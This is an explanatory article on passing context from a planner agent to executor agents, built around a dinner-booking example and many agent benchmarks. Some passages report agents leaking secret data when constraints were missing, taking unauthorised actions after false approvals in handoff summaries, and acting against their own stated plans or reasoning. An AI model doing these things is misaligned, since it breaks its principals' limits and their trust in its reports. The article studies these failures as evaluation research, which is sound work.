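In the dinner example, an executor checking whether a venue suits the user should have her words and the venue's details. If it also has twenty messages in which the planner argues for the family-run restaurant, it may accept the two rooms of 20, as the planner did.

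A copy of the planner's history may also be incomplete. LangChain notes that if the software has already compacted that history, the fork inherits the compacted version, not the original messages. If the remark about stairs was lost in an earlier summary, the copy won't include it. Copying the conversation also gives the executor many more private details that it could reveal. If the merger is still confidential, for example, an executor with the whole conversation in its context could mention it in an email to a restaurant.

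### Choosing how much to pass on

The planner should begin every handoff with a complete statement of the requirements that apply now, whether or not a history follows. IntentFlux supports this fairly well, because models did much better with the final request alone than with the conversation that led to it. For a self-contained job, such as checking whether one restaurant is free on 12 March, a two-line statement may be enough on its own.

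When the planner has to interpret what the user wants, the brief should also include her exact words and the options she accepted or rejected. Liu's results with longer notes make this plausible, but they come from games, so applying them to a person's wishes is a matter of judgement, as is how many quotations to include. In Liu's game worlds, notes stopped improving somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 characters, although a perfect note needed only 300. There is no reason to expect the same figures for a brief about a dinner.

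An executor that continues unfinished work should also receive a summary of that work, written from the full record. The coding studies support this when the executor is no stronger than the model that did the earlier work. The full history or a copy makes sense if the details are hard to summarise, as when the planner has already exchanged a dozen emails with a restaurant about the menu and the deposit. No study identifies when a summary stops being enough, so the planner or its developer has to judge that too. A reviewer should get the user's words and the finished result but not the planner's reasoning, though only practitioners' advice supports this.

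When the planner is unsure which of two lengths of brief to use, the longer one is usually better. By the rough counts for the dinner, adding quotations to a long brief adds about 4,000 tokens over a 20-step search, while a full history adds 300,000. It is harder for the planner to judge whether it has understood the user, because a misreading gives no obvious sign. It should therefore quote the sentence behind any interpretation that could change the choice of venue, even when the meaning seems plain.

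## Letting the executor ask questions or look things up

A planner that quotes the user's remarks still has to predict which ones will matter. The executor can judge this better because by the time it has to choose between two restaurants, for example, it has details of both. If it can question the planner or the user, or search a stored record, the planner doesn't have to foresee every choice.

### Quiet or price

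Suppose the brief for the dinner contains the firm requirements and mentions that the user likes quiet places. The executor finds two suitable restaurants and writes to the planner:

> Two venues meet every firm requirement. One is quiet and costs 1,980 euros in total. The other is beside a busy bar and costs 1,700 euros. Does quiet matter more to the user than saving 280 euros? The quiet venue will hold its room until 5 p.m. I will compare the menus while I wait, and I won't book anything until you reply.

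The planner searches its conversation with the user. If she said, "I don't need to save money, I just can't go over 2,000," the planner can quote her and choose the quiet restaurant. If she never discussed it, the planner sends her both descriptions. She picks the quiet one because people who have just met need to hear each other. The planner passes her exact words to the executor, which makes the booking.

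The planner could hardly have settled this in the brief, since nobody knew the price difference until the executor had searched. The user also found it easier to choose between two real restaurants than to say how much she would pay for less noise. She volunteered a reason for her choice, which the executor can use again if the booking fails.

### Question channels, shared files and searchable memory

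In many systems, a planner can change an executor's instructions only after the executor has finished or hit an error. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an executor pause at any step and send the planner its progress, a proposed change and the evidence for that change. The planner can revise the goal, context, tools or budget, and the executor then carries on with its earlier work still in its context.

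Executors running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 55.5% of the time with this channel on GAIA2, a set of digital-assistant tasks in which circumstances can change partway through. A single agent succeeded 44.5% of the time, and the best of the other planner-executor systems 43.8%. Separately, Feng and colleagues took tools away from executors at random, and the executors recovered in 92% of cases. That result may not extend to missing preferences, which may never cause an error the way a missing tool does as soon as the executor tries to use it.

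Feng and colleagues also used the executors' requests to train the planner. If a request exposed a fault in the planner's earlier instructions, the training pushed the planner to write better instructions. A small planner trained this way scored 49.2% on GAIA2, compared with 46.1% without this feedback. The gain is modest, but it suggests that questions can improve later briefs as well as the current task.

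Executors can also question each other. Soldani describes "agent teams" in Claude Code, whose members exchange messages and share a task list.

A shared file is simpler, because nobody has to be available to answer. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checked proofs in which executors can't see the planner's conversation. The planner can attach read-only files instead, such as a style guide or a list of false statements with counterexamples. Srivastava and colleagues similarly plan to give their executor the interface description as a file. For the dinner, the file could list the current requirements, each followed by the user's own words on it.

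If the file is long, the executor can start with an index. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a compact plan links to detailed records of objectives and decisions, which stay outside the model's context until it retrieves them. This avoids carrying the whole history through every step, but the executor has to recognise from the index when an entry is relevant to its choice.

Searchable memory can also cover earlier conversations and past behaviour. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that users state from those that a system infers. Stated preferences are often more informative, but there are fewer of them. If a search shows that the user booked three quiet restaurants last year, the executor has evidence of her taste but no instruction from her. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), the executor's prompt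 includes a preview of the stored material and an instruction to retrieve more if details are missing. It also includes a warning that the material may be wrong, and the model must report how it used the material. With such a report, the planner could see which of the user's remarks had led to a booking.

### AgentAsk and a separate questioner

A third model can look for gaps on the executor's behalf. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts a small model at each handoff to read the message before the next agent acts on it. This model decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. To design it, Lin and colleagues had annotators classify handoff errors in 824 logs. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8% of the errors, missing information 29.1%, confusion over what a name or variable referred to 27.3%, and tasks sent to an agent without the right skills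 6.8%.

Lin and colleagues first trained the small model to imitate a stronger model's questions. They then trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct final answers and questions that resolved a problem at once, and penalising frequent questions.

They added it to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on maths, programming and general knowledge. Average scores rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 4.69 points comes from a version in which GPT-5, a much larger model, asked the questions. On one set of school maths problems, the small model increased running time by 8% and cost by 4.9%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

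This is a good result for the resources used, but the other agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. More importantly, each problem came with everything needed to solve it. Asking a question could recover a number that one agent had dropped, but no agent needed to ask what a particular person would like. A model that checked the dinner brief would also need to see the user's conversation, because the brief contains no sign that two teams have merged.

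### Briefs that look complete

An executor asks only if it notices that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this by removing or obscuring three to five important details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person who had the answers. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A request to count "quick pit stops", for example, seems clear until the agent has to write a query and needs a cutoff in seconds.

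Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. A planner that asks "Any questions?" as it sends the brief would therefore probably miss most gaps of this kind.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents were especially unlikely to ask about constraints. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the other six had a goal, context or constraint that was either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. Agents given the complete version finished the work in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. The table shows three of the other versions.

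| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Asked for clarification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

An agent that hasn't been told its constraints can finish the job without noticing a problem, whereas one that hasn't been told its goal soon gets stuck. Marking agents against rules that nobody gave them puts them in the same position as an executor whose planner left out a constraint, though it may seem harsh.

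Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised compliance by 4.2 points when constraints were ambiguous and 4.7 when they were missing, to an average of only 30.1%. The gains are small mainly because so few agents asked. When constraints were missing, 64.8% of the runs that included a question would have succeeded with complete information, but those runs accounted for only 4.2% of the failures that complete information could have prevented.

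The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to get an executor to ask more questions without changing its model.

### Preferences without a handoff

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that dealt directly with a user. The agents operated a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and had a history of 3,051 events from an invented person's life. They received 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history identifies the restaurant, but the agent can learn the time and the number of people only by asking the simulated user.

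Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, completing 47.7% of the tasks without error. It completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right. On decisions that depended on information only the user had, it scored 51.3%, and it asked for 44% of that information.

These tests had no planner, brief or handoff, so delegation can't have caused the failures. Executors would probably still make some mistakes about preferences even if every brief were perfect, or if they could talk to the user directly.

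Ning and colleagues examined failed runs by two of the models. Sometimes the agent didn't recognise that it had a decision to make. For example, when a user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent kept the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the gap and guessed. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then decided against it.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. An executor would probably ask what to do if a trade fair had filled every large room in the city. It would have less reason to ask if two available restaurants both met the brief, because it could book either one.

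Requiring agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting helped considerably. With this requirement, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85.0% of the information that only the user had, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The early check may have worked better here than HiL-Bench's results would suggest because a missing travel date is easy to spot in a request.

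Given the 50 most relevant events from the user's history, Qwen3.8-27B correctly made 63% of the decisions that the history could settle, up from 35% with no history. The full history did not improve on this. But as the model saw more history, it asked for less of the information that only the user had, 21.2% with the full history compared with 33.6% with none. An executor with a searchable memory might likewise infer a plausible answer when it should ask.

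### Delay, interruptions, guesses and privacy

A late answer may be of little use. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at set points during a task. In one group of tasks, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 0.40 if agents never learned a missing goal, 0.78 if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three-tenths, and 0.39 at seven-tenths. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway. At nine-tenths, agents did worse with it than without it, perhaps because they had to reconcile it with finished work. The models date from 2025, and some of the averages are based on few tasks. Still, it makes sense for an executor to ask about the purpose of a dinner before it starts comparing restaurants.

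Many questions also waste the user's attention. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports 609 questions from agents operating computers for simulated users. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

The answers can also be wrong. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* added details that weren't in the task in 78% of their answers, and contradicted the task in 9%. Runs with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14 and the rest averaged 0.29, though the tasks in the lower-scoring group may also have been harder. A planner that answers for the user could make the same mistake. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, GPT-5 mistook a novel for a song, so an executor that asked which was meant would have been asking the model that made the error. A planner should therefore quote the user, pass the question on to her, or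 tell the executor that she hasn't said.

A shared file of the user's words carries the same privacy risk as a copied conversation. A planner that answers questions can share less, for instance by writing "choose one room" without explaining why. In *AM-Bench*, agents running GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs when the task left out the constraints, but in one run when the task was stated in full. A searchable record therefore needs access limits that software enforces.

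### When to ask, look up or proceed

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out when an agent should ask a person and when it should search existing records. Their model accounts for the effort of searching, the interruption to the person, the time she spends answering, and the delay to the task. An agent that can do other work while it waits may do best to ask at once, while one with nothing else to do is often better off searching first. After asking, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

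For an agent that has asked and has no other work, another search is worthwhile while

q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, and c is the cost of searching. The person's time to answer costs η, and each hour of delay costs w. The chance that she is available in any given hour is a, so the expected wait is 1/a hours.

Suppose a search costs 1 euro, the user's answer costs 2 euros of her time, each hour's delay costs 5 euros, and she is available half the time. A successful search then saves 2 + 5/0.5 = 12 euros, so the executor should search if its chance of success is above 8.3%. If there is a 60% chance that the record contains the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 14% for the third and 7.9% for the fourth. The executor should stop after three failed searches.

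The model assumes that the agent knows what is missing and that the answers it gets are correct, but the benchmarks show that neither assumption is safe.

An executor also needs to know what kind of doubt it has. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents rate their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about what the user wants. An agent should proceed carefully when many similar products match a clear request, but ask when the user requests a shirt without giving a size.

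These findings suggest that an executor should first look for the answer in any record likely to contain it. If no record has it, the executor should ask when the expected harm of guessing, estimated the same way as for a fact left out of the brief, outweighs the burden of asking. It should always ask before taking an action that it can't undo or may not have permission to take.

Otherwise the executor should proceed and report its assumption with the result, as in "I chose the lemon tart because the brief doesn't mention dessert." *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises developers to log what each agent inferred from the information it received, so they can trace an invented detail to its source.

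Because executors often overlook gaps, the planner should also tell them when to check. The executor should check early, to establish the purpose of the task, and again after it has seen the options, just before it commits to anything. At the second check, it should list how the leading options differ and mark which differences the brief settles. No published experiment appears to have tested this pair of checks on briefs from a planner.

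Any resulting question should describe the options fully. Suppose the quiet restaurant at 1,980 euros had two rooms of 20 and the brief had left out the merger. An executor that asked only about quiet and price would get an honest answer, "quiet", and book the two separate rooms. If the question also mentioned the rooms, the user could object.

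## Testing whether a handoff kept what mattered

Several of these measures have no published test on planners' briefs, so developers who adopt them need to test them themselves. They can list what matters in the record, score the brief against that list, run the same executor on different inputs, and then change one of the user's wishes to see whether the result changes too. Each step has a precedent in published research, though mostly in settings without a planner.

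### A list written before the brief

The tester should make the list before the planner writes anything, because someone who has already read a sensible-looking brief is less likely to notice that it doesn't mention the two teams. Each entry should contain one fact, preference or reason, along with the user's own words, how firmly she meant it, and which of the executor's choices it could affect.

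Even a skilled person's brief may have gaps, so it may not be a good enough standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that writes up medical consultations. They first compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

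Fox and colleagues therefore worked from the transcripts. They extracted the facts without looking at the notes, then had three models criticise the list. In a test on consultations with known contents, extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts. Models were much worse at judging which facts were important. When two leading models graded the same details, their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa reached 0.66, though the pair of models and the details were also different. A rubric for the dinner might count an entry as critical if ignoring it would keep a guest out or defeat the purpose of the evening.

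### Scoring the brief

Suppose the planner then writes:

> Find an independent restaurant in the city centre for a 40-person dinner on 12 March to celebrate the merger of two teams. The budget is around 2,000 euros. Two guests cannot manage stairs, so rule out any venue with steps on the way to the table.

The tester scores each entry on the list as present, absent, altered or no longer binding:

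| Entry on the list | Score | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 guests on 12 March | Present | Same number and date |
| No steps, because two guests cannot manage stairs | Present | The brief gives both the rule and the reason for it |
| No more than 2,000 euros | No longer binding | "Around" lets the executor go over |
| Prefers independent restaurants | Altered | A preference has become a requirement |
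| Prefers quiet restaurants | Absent | |
| The merged teams should talk to each other | Altered | A celebration has replaced the user's purpose |

The tester should also check every statement in the brief against the record, because a list of what the user said can't reveal what the brief added. Here, that check would catch "in the city centre", which she never said. The individual scores are more useful than the total of two out of six, since the altered reason could do much more harm than the missing preference.

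A tester with thousands of briefs to score will want a model to do it, but models are poor at an important part of the job, which is noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues made 495 pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error, and tested whether model graders gave the flawed note a lower score. Across eight grader designs, the success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where guessing would give 0.50. Rewording the prompt and having graders vote didn't help them detect omissions well enough to be useful.

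Graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One method of this kind flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions. A grader given an already checked list of facts might do better because it wouldn't have to make its own, but a person should still review a sample of the entries it marks as present.

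A brief can mention a requirement without keeping it binding. To check how they had scored whether requirements stayed binding, Sun and colleagues gave 240 handoffs to a panel of five models without revealing how each handoff was produced or what the executor did next. A tester should also hide the outcome, since a grader that knows the dinner went well may be more willing to count "around 2,000 euros" as a binding limit.

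### The same executor with three inputs

The scores measure what the brief lost, but not whether the loss affected the result. To find out, the tester compares runs in which the executor gets the planner's brief, the full record, or the checked list of everything relevant. The model, tools, time limit and set of restaurants stay the same across runs. The restaurants should be simulated so that one run can't take a room that another needs.

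*AdaptArena* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that use websites on a person's behalf, giving them no profile of the user, a complete and correct profile, or only the one preference that the task required. The last condition tests only whether the agent can apply the relevant preference, because the agent doesn't have to identify it first. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* likewise compared condensed notes and a full history with a statement of the correct answers.

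Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks like the dinner. A run succeeds if the venue meets every firm requirement and is the one that the user's preferences and reasons favour. All the figures in this table are invented:

| What the executor receives | Success |
| --- | --- |
| The planner's brief | 55% |
| The full record | 65% |
| The checked list | 85% |

The 10-point gap between the brief and the record suggests that the brief left out something the executor could have used. The record contains everything on the list, so the 20-point gap between the record and the list suggests that the executor has trouble finding what matters in a long conversation. Even with the list, the executor fails 15% of tasks. It may be failing to use what it has read, or it may just be bad at searching for restaurants.

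None of these gaps isolates a single cause. A brief loses content, but it also gives the executor less to read. If omissions lower the score by 25 points and the shorter text raises it by 15, the result is the same ten-point gap, and if the two effects were equal, a planner could omit a great deal without any gap appearing. The list is shorter than the record and worded differently, and whoever made it already did part of the executor's job by deciding what is relevant. The 30-point gap between the brief and the list is a better guide to how much improved briefing could help, because both texts are short. It probably overstates the benefit, though, since no working planner has a person to check its list.

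A tester can partly control for length by adding irrelevant text. *APeB* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, replaced each user's history with another user's history of the same length. Over 500 sessions, three models did about as well with the wrong history as with none, and substantially better with the right one, so the benefit came from the history's content rather than the added length. For the dinner, the tester could use an unrelated conversation to pad the brief to the length of the record. The padding shouldn't include another host's date or budget, because the executor might follow them.

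To control for wording, the tester can change one sentence and leave everything else alone. Chu (2026) did this in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* with summaries that agents wrote for their successors. Some summaries stated permissions or restrictions that the record didn't support, so Chu reran the successor from the same point with those sentences replaced by neutral filler. Removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. For false restrictions, the planned test found no significant effect, and a follow-up found only a fragile one. The tester in the dinner example could add a sentence about the teams to the planner's brief in some runs and an equally long irrelevant sentence in others. If success rises only with the sentence about the teams, those tasks were failing because the brief left out the reason.

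The test also needs enough tasks. With 100 independent tasks for each input, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400, it runs from about 3 to 17 points. Using the same tasks for all three inputs and comparing the results task by task would usually narrow the interval.

Liu also recommends that any test of a handoff use a graded score, which would distinguish a venue that meets five of the six entries from one that meets two. Liu's other recommendation is to include a run in which the first agent hands over nothing. In the dinner example, the executor would receive only the user's opening instruction. If it also succeeded 55% of the time, the planner's brief would have added nothing.

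### Changing one preference or reason

Comparing inputs requires a correct answer for every task, and people may disagree about which restaurant is best. Software testers face the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, when nobody knows a program's correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way around it called metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether the outputs of related runs compare as they should. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives examples of two kinds of check. Paraphrasing the input should not change the output, and swapping two things in a one-way relation should reverse it.

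Suppose the executor has to choose between a restaurant with better food but two separate rooms of 20, and one with plainer food that seats all 40 people together. In the original record, the user wants two merged teams to talk to each other. The tester makes a copy of the record in which each team is saying goodbye to its own manager and wants privacy for the speeches. The planner writes a new brief from each version, and the executor chooses a restaurant based on each brief. It should choose the single room for the original and the two rooms for the copy.

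If the executor picks the two rooms both times, the tester can compare the briefs. If neither brief mentions the purpose, the planner lost it, and if both state it correctly, the executor didn't act on it. If the executor picks the single room both times, the original result was right, but not because of the user's reason. Perhaps the executor always prefers one room for a party of 40. An ordinary test would have counted that dinner as a success without revealing any fault in the brief. The authorisation check in Sun's experiment hid faulty handoffs in the same way.

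The tester should write down the expected change before running anything, because either restaurant is easy to justify afterwards. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) does this when it changes a fact about a patient. A model scores 0 if it ignores the change in its recommendation, 0.5 if it acknowledges the change but recommends the same thing, and 1 if it updates the recommendation correctly. An executor that writes "the teams should mix" in its report and then books separate rooms would score 0.5.

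Models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so the tester should run each version several times. If the executor chose the single room in nine of ten runs from the original and two of ten from the copy, the reason clearly mattered. Counts of nine and eight would suggest that it had little or no effect. The tester should also change a detail that ought to make no difference, such as which colleague has just moved to the north of the city. If the executor switches restaurants because of that change, it is responding to something other than the user's wishes.

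Changing every trace of a fact in a record is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a conversation about the dinner includes a passing joke about "our new colleagues upstairs", a planner could infer the merger from it. The tester has to find and change such traces too, or the planner would work from a record that contradicts itself.

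### Plans that executors don't follow

A complete brief can still have little effect. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues separated choosing a poor plan from failing to carry one out. They used three models and four benchmarks: a text-based household simulation, a set of software bugs and two sets of web tasks. In one set-up, a model chose a way of planning, wrote a plan and passed it as text to a general-purpose executor running on the same model. A program then checked whether the executor had carried out the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

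The executor followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the coding tasks and one set of web tasks, depending on the model and task. (The abstract gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out one model's 12.1% on coding.) On the other web tasks, it followed the plan in 42% to 68% of runs. Executors followed longer plans less often. In the household simulation, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps and 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

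To separate the two faults, Oota and colleagues also built software that enforced each way of planning, and ran every task with each one. In the household simulation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 48.0% of the time when it had the plan only as text, 72.1% when software enforced the way of planning the model had chosen, and 91.8% when the software always used search, which tries several plans and picks the best attempt. The first rise, of 24 points, suggests a fault in execution, and the further 20 points suggest a fault in choosing how to plan. Both figures are approximate, because search gets more attempts at each task. But the extra attempts don't explain all of search's advantage, because it still beat three ordinary attempts with the same judge by 12 to 38 points, depending on the model.

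A plan's apparent quality was a poor predictor of whether it would work. A model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 in the set-up that succeeded 48% of the time and 2.53 in the one that succeeded about 91% of the time. Within each set-up, the correlation between a plan's grade and success was no stronger than 0.181. A developer who has a model rate briefs for general quality could easily have the same problem, which is another reason to score briefs against a list.

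These results apply only partly to briefs. The plans were lists of steps, not statements of what a user wanted, and departing from a plan can be sensible. For example, an executor that finds the perfect restaurant on its first call has no reason to make the other nine calls in its plan. People also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators who checked 100 household runs agreed with the program at kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, and with each other at 0.35.

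### What the MAST taxonomy counted

Earlier research mostly looked for faults in finished runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. The accompanying data cover more than 1,600 runs of seven systems.

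Cemri and colleagues classed 32.3% of the failures they labelled as misalignment between agents, which isn't the same as the share due to lost context. The largest part, 13.2% of all failures, consists of agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning, which can happen without a handoff. Withholding information from another agent accounts for only 0.85% of all failures. Loss of conversation history accounts for another 2.8%, but their taxonomy, MAST, puts it in a different group.

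These small figures don't show that lost context is rare either. A model applied the labels, and it agreed well with experts (a kappa of 0.77), but Fox's graders were worst at finding omissions. The runs were also of benchmark tasks, which rarely involve a long conversation in which a user reveals her preferences. The shares also depend on the systems in the sample. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, notes that several kinds of misalignment can occur only if agents communicate. One of the most common errors in its failed runs was ignoring another agent's input, so a message can arrive intact and still have no effect.

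He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used 1,012 of the MAST runs to estimate how often a single brief goes wrong. If each brief fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in h handoffs is

1 − (1 − q)^h

He estimated q, the chance that a handoff fails, at 6.1%, or about one in sixteen. ChatDev, a system that divides software development among several roles, had a median of 14 handoffs, which gives a 59% chance of at least one failure. In the labeled data, 62% of its runs had misalignment. But the estimate comes almost entirely from ChatDev and one other system, because the number of handoffs barely varied in the other three. Runs that go wrong may also produce more handoffs, which would inflate q. Also, He counted every kind of misalignment, including agents that acted against their own reasoning. Counting only agents that wandered from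 the task or ignored another agent's input lowers the rate to 2.3%, or about one in 43.

Later work has tried to find faults that MAST's labels miss. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to search 1,828 runs, both successes and failures, for less obvious errors. When two people checked 45 of the runs, they found 21 more errors, only five of which both had spotted. Many of the disputed cases depended on evidence from distant parts of a run. Spotting an omission from a brief can easily require such evidence, since the user's remark may come an hour before the executor's mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only runs with wrong answers, so it can't show how often a poor message precedes a good result. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on failures of multi-agent systems, notes that agents often fail to combine what each knows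 even when their messages get through.

*Aegis* (2025) inserted MAST's 14 kinds of error into runs of six systems, which produced 9,533 examples with known faults, so there was no need to guess the cause. A tester can do the same on a small scale by deleting the user's reason from a good brief and checking whether the grader notices. If it doesn't, its scores for the planner's real briefs aren't very reliable.

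### Invented users and unstated wishes

Most of these tests use invented facts, which a model can't have learned in training. If two guests need step-free access, for instance, the model has to get that from the record. But an invented preference is usually easier to pass on than a real one, because the task's writer stated it clearly and made sure it mattered. For example, only 739 of the 1,130 candidate tasks for HSC-Bench passed a screening that checked, among other things, whether a model needed the history to do them. Loss rates from such tests are useful for comparing two planners but are a poor estimate of how often a planner fails its users.

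Real users also can't list everything they care about. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about times an agent had handled a task unexpectedly. Without prompting, the participants often couldn't recall the range of failures they had experienced, but concrete scenarios helped them remember. They also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. A tester who asks the host what matters to her will probably get an incomplete list, and a brief won't lose points for omitting a wish that isn't on it.

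Showing her results may work better. The tester could show her the venue the executor chose using the brief and the one it chose using the checked list, without saying which is which, and ask which she would book and why. If she prefers the one from the brief because it has a terrace where people can wander, the list was missing something. Both runs may have overlooked the same wish, so the tester should also show her a few venues the executor rejected.
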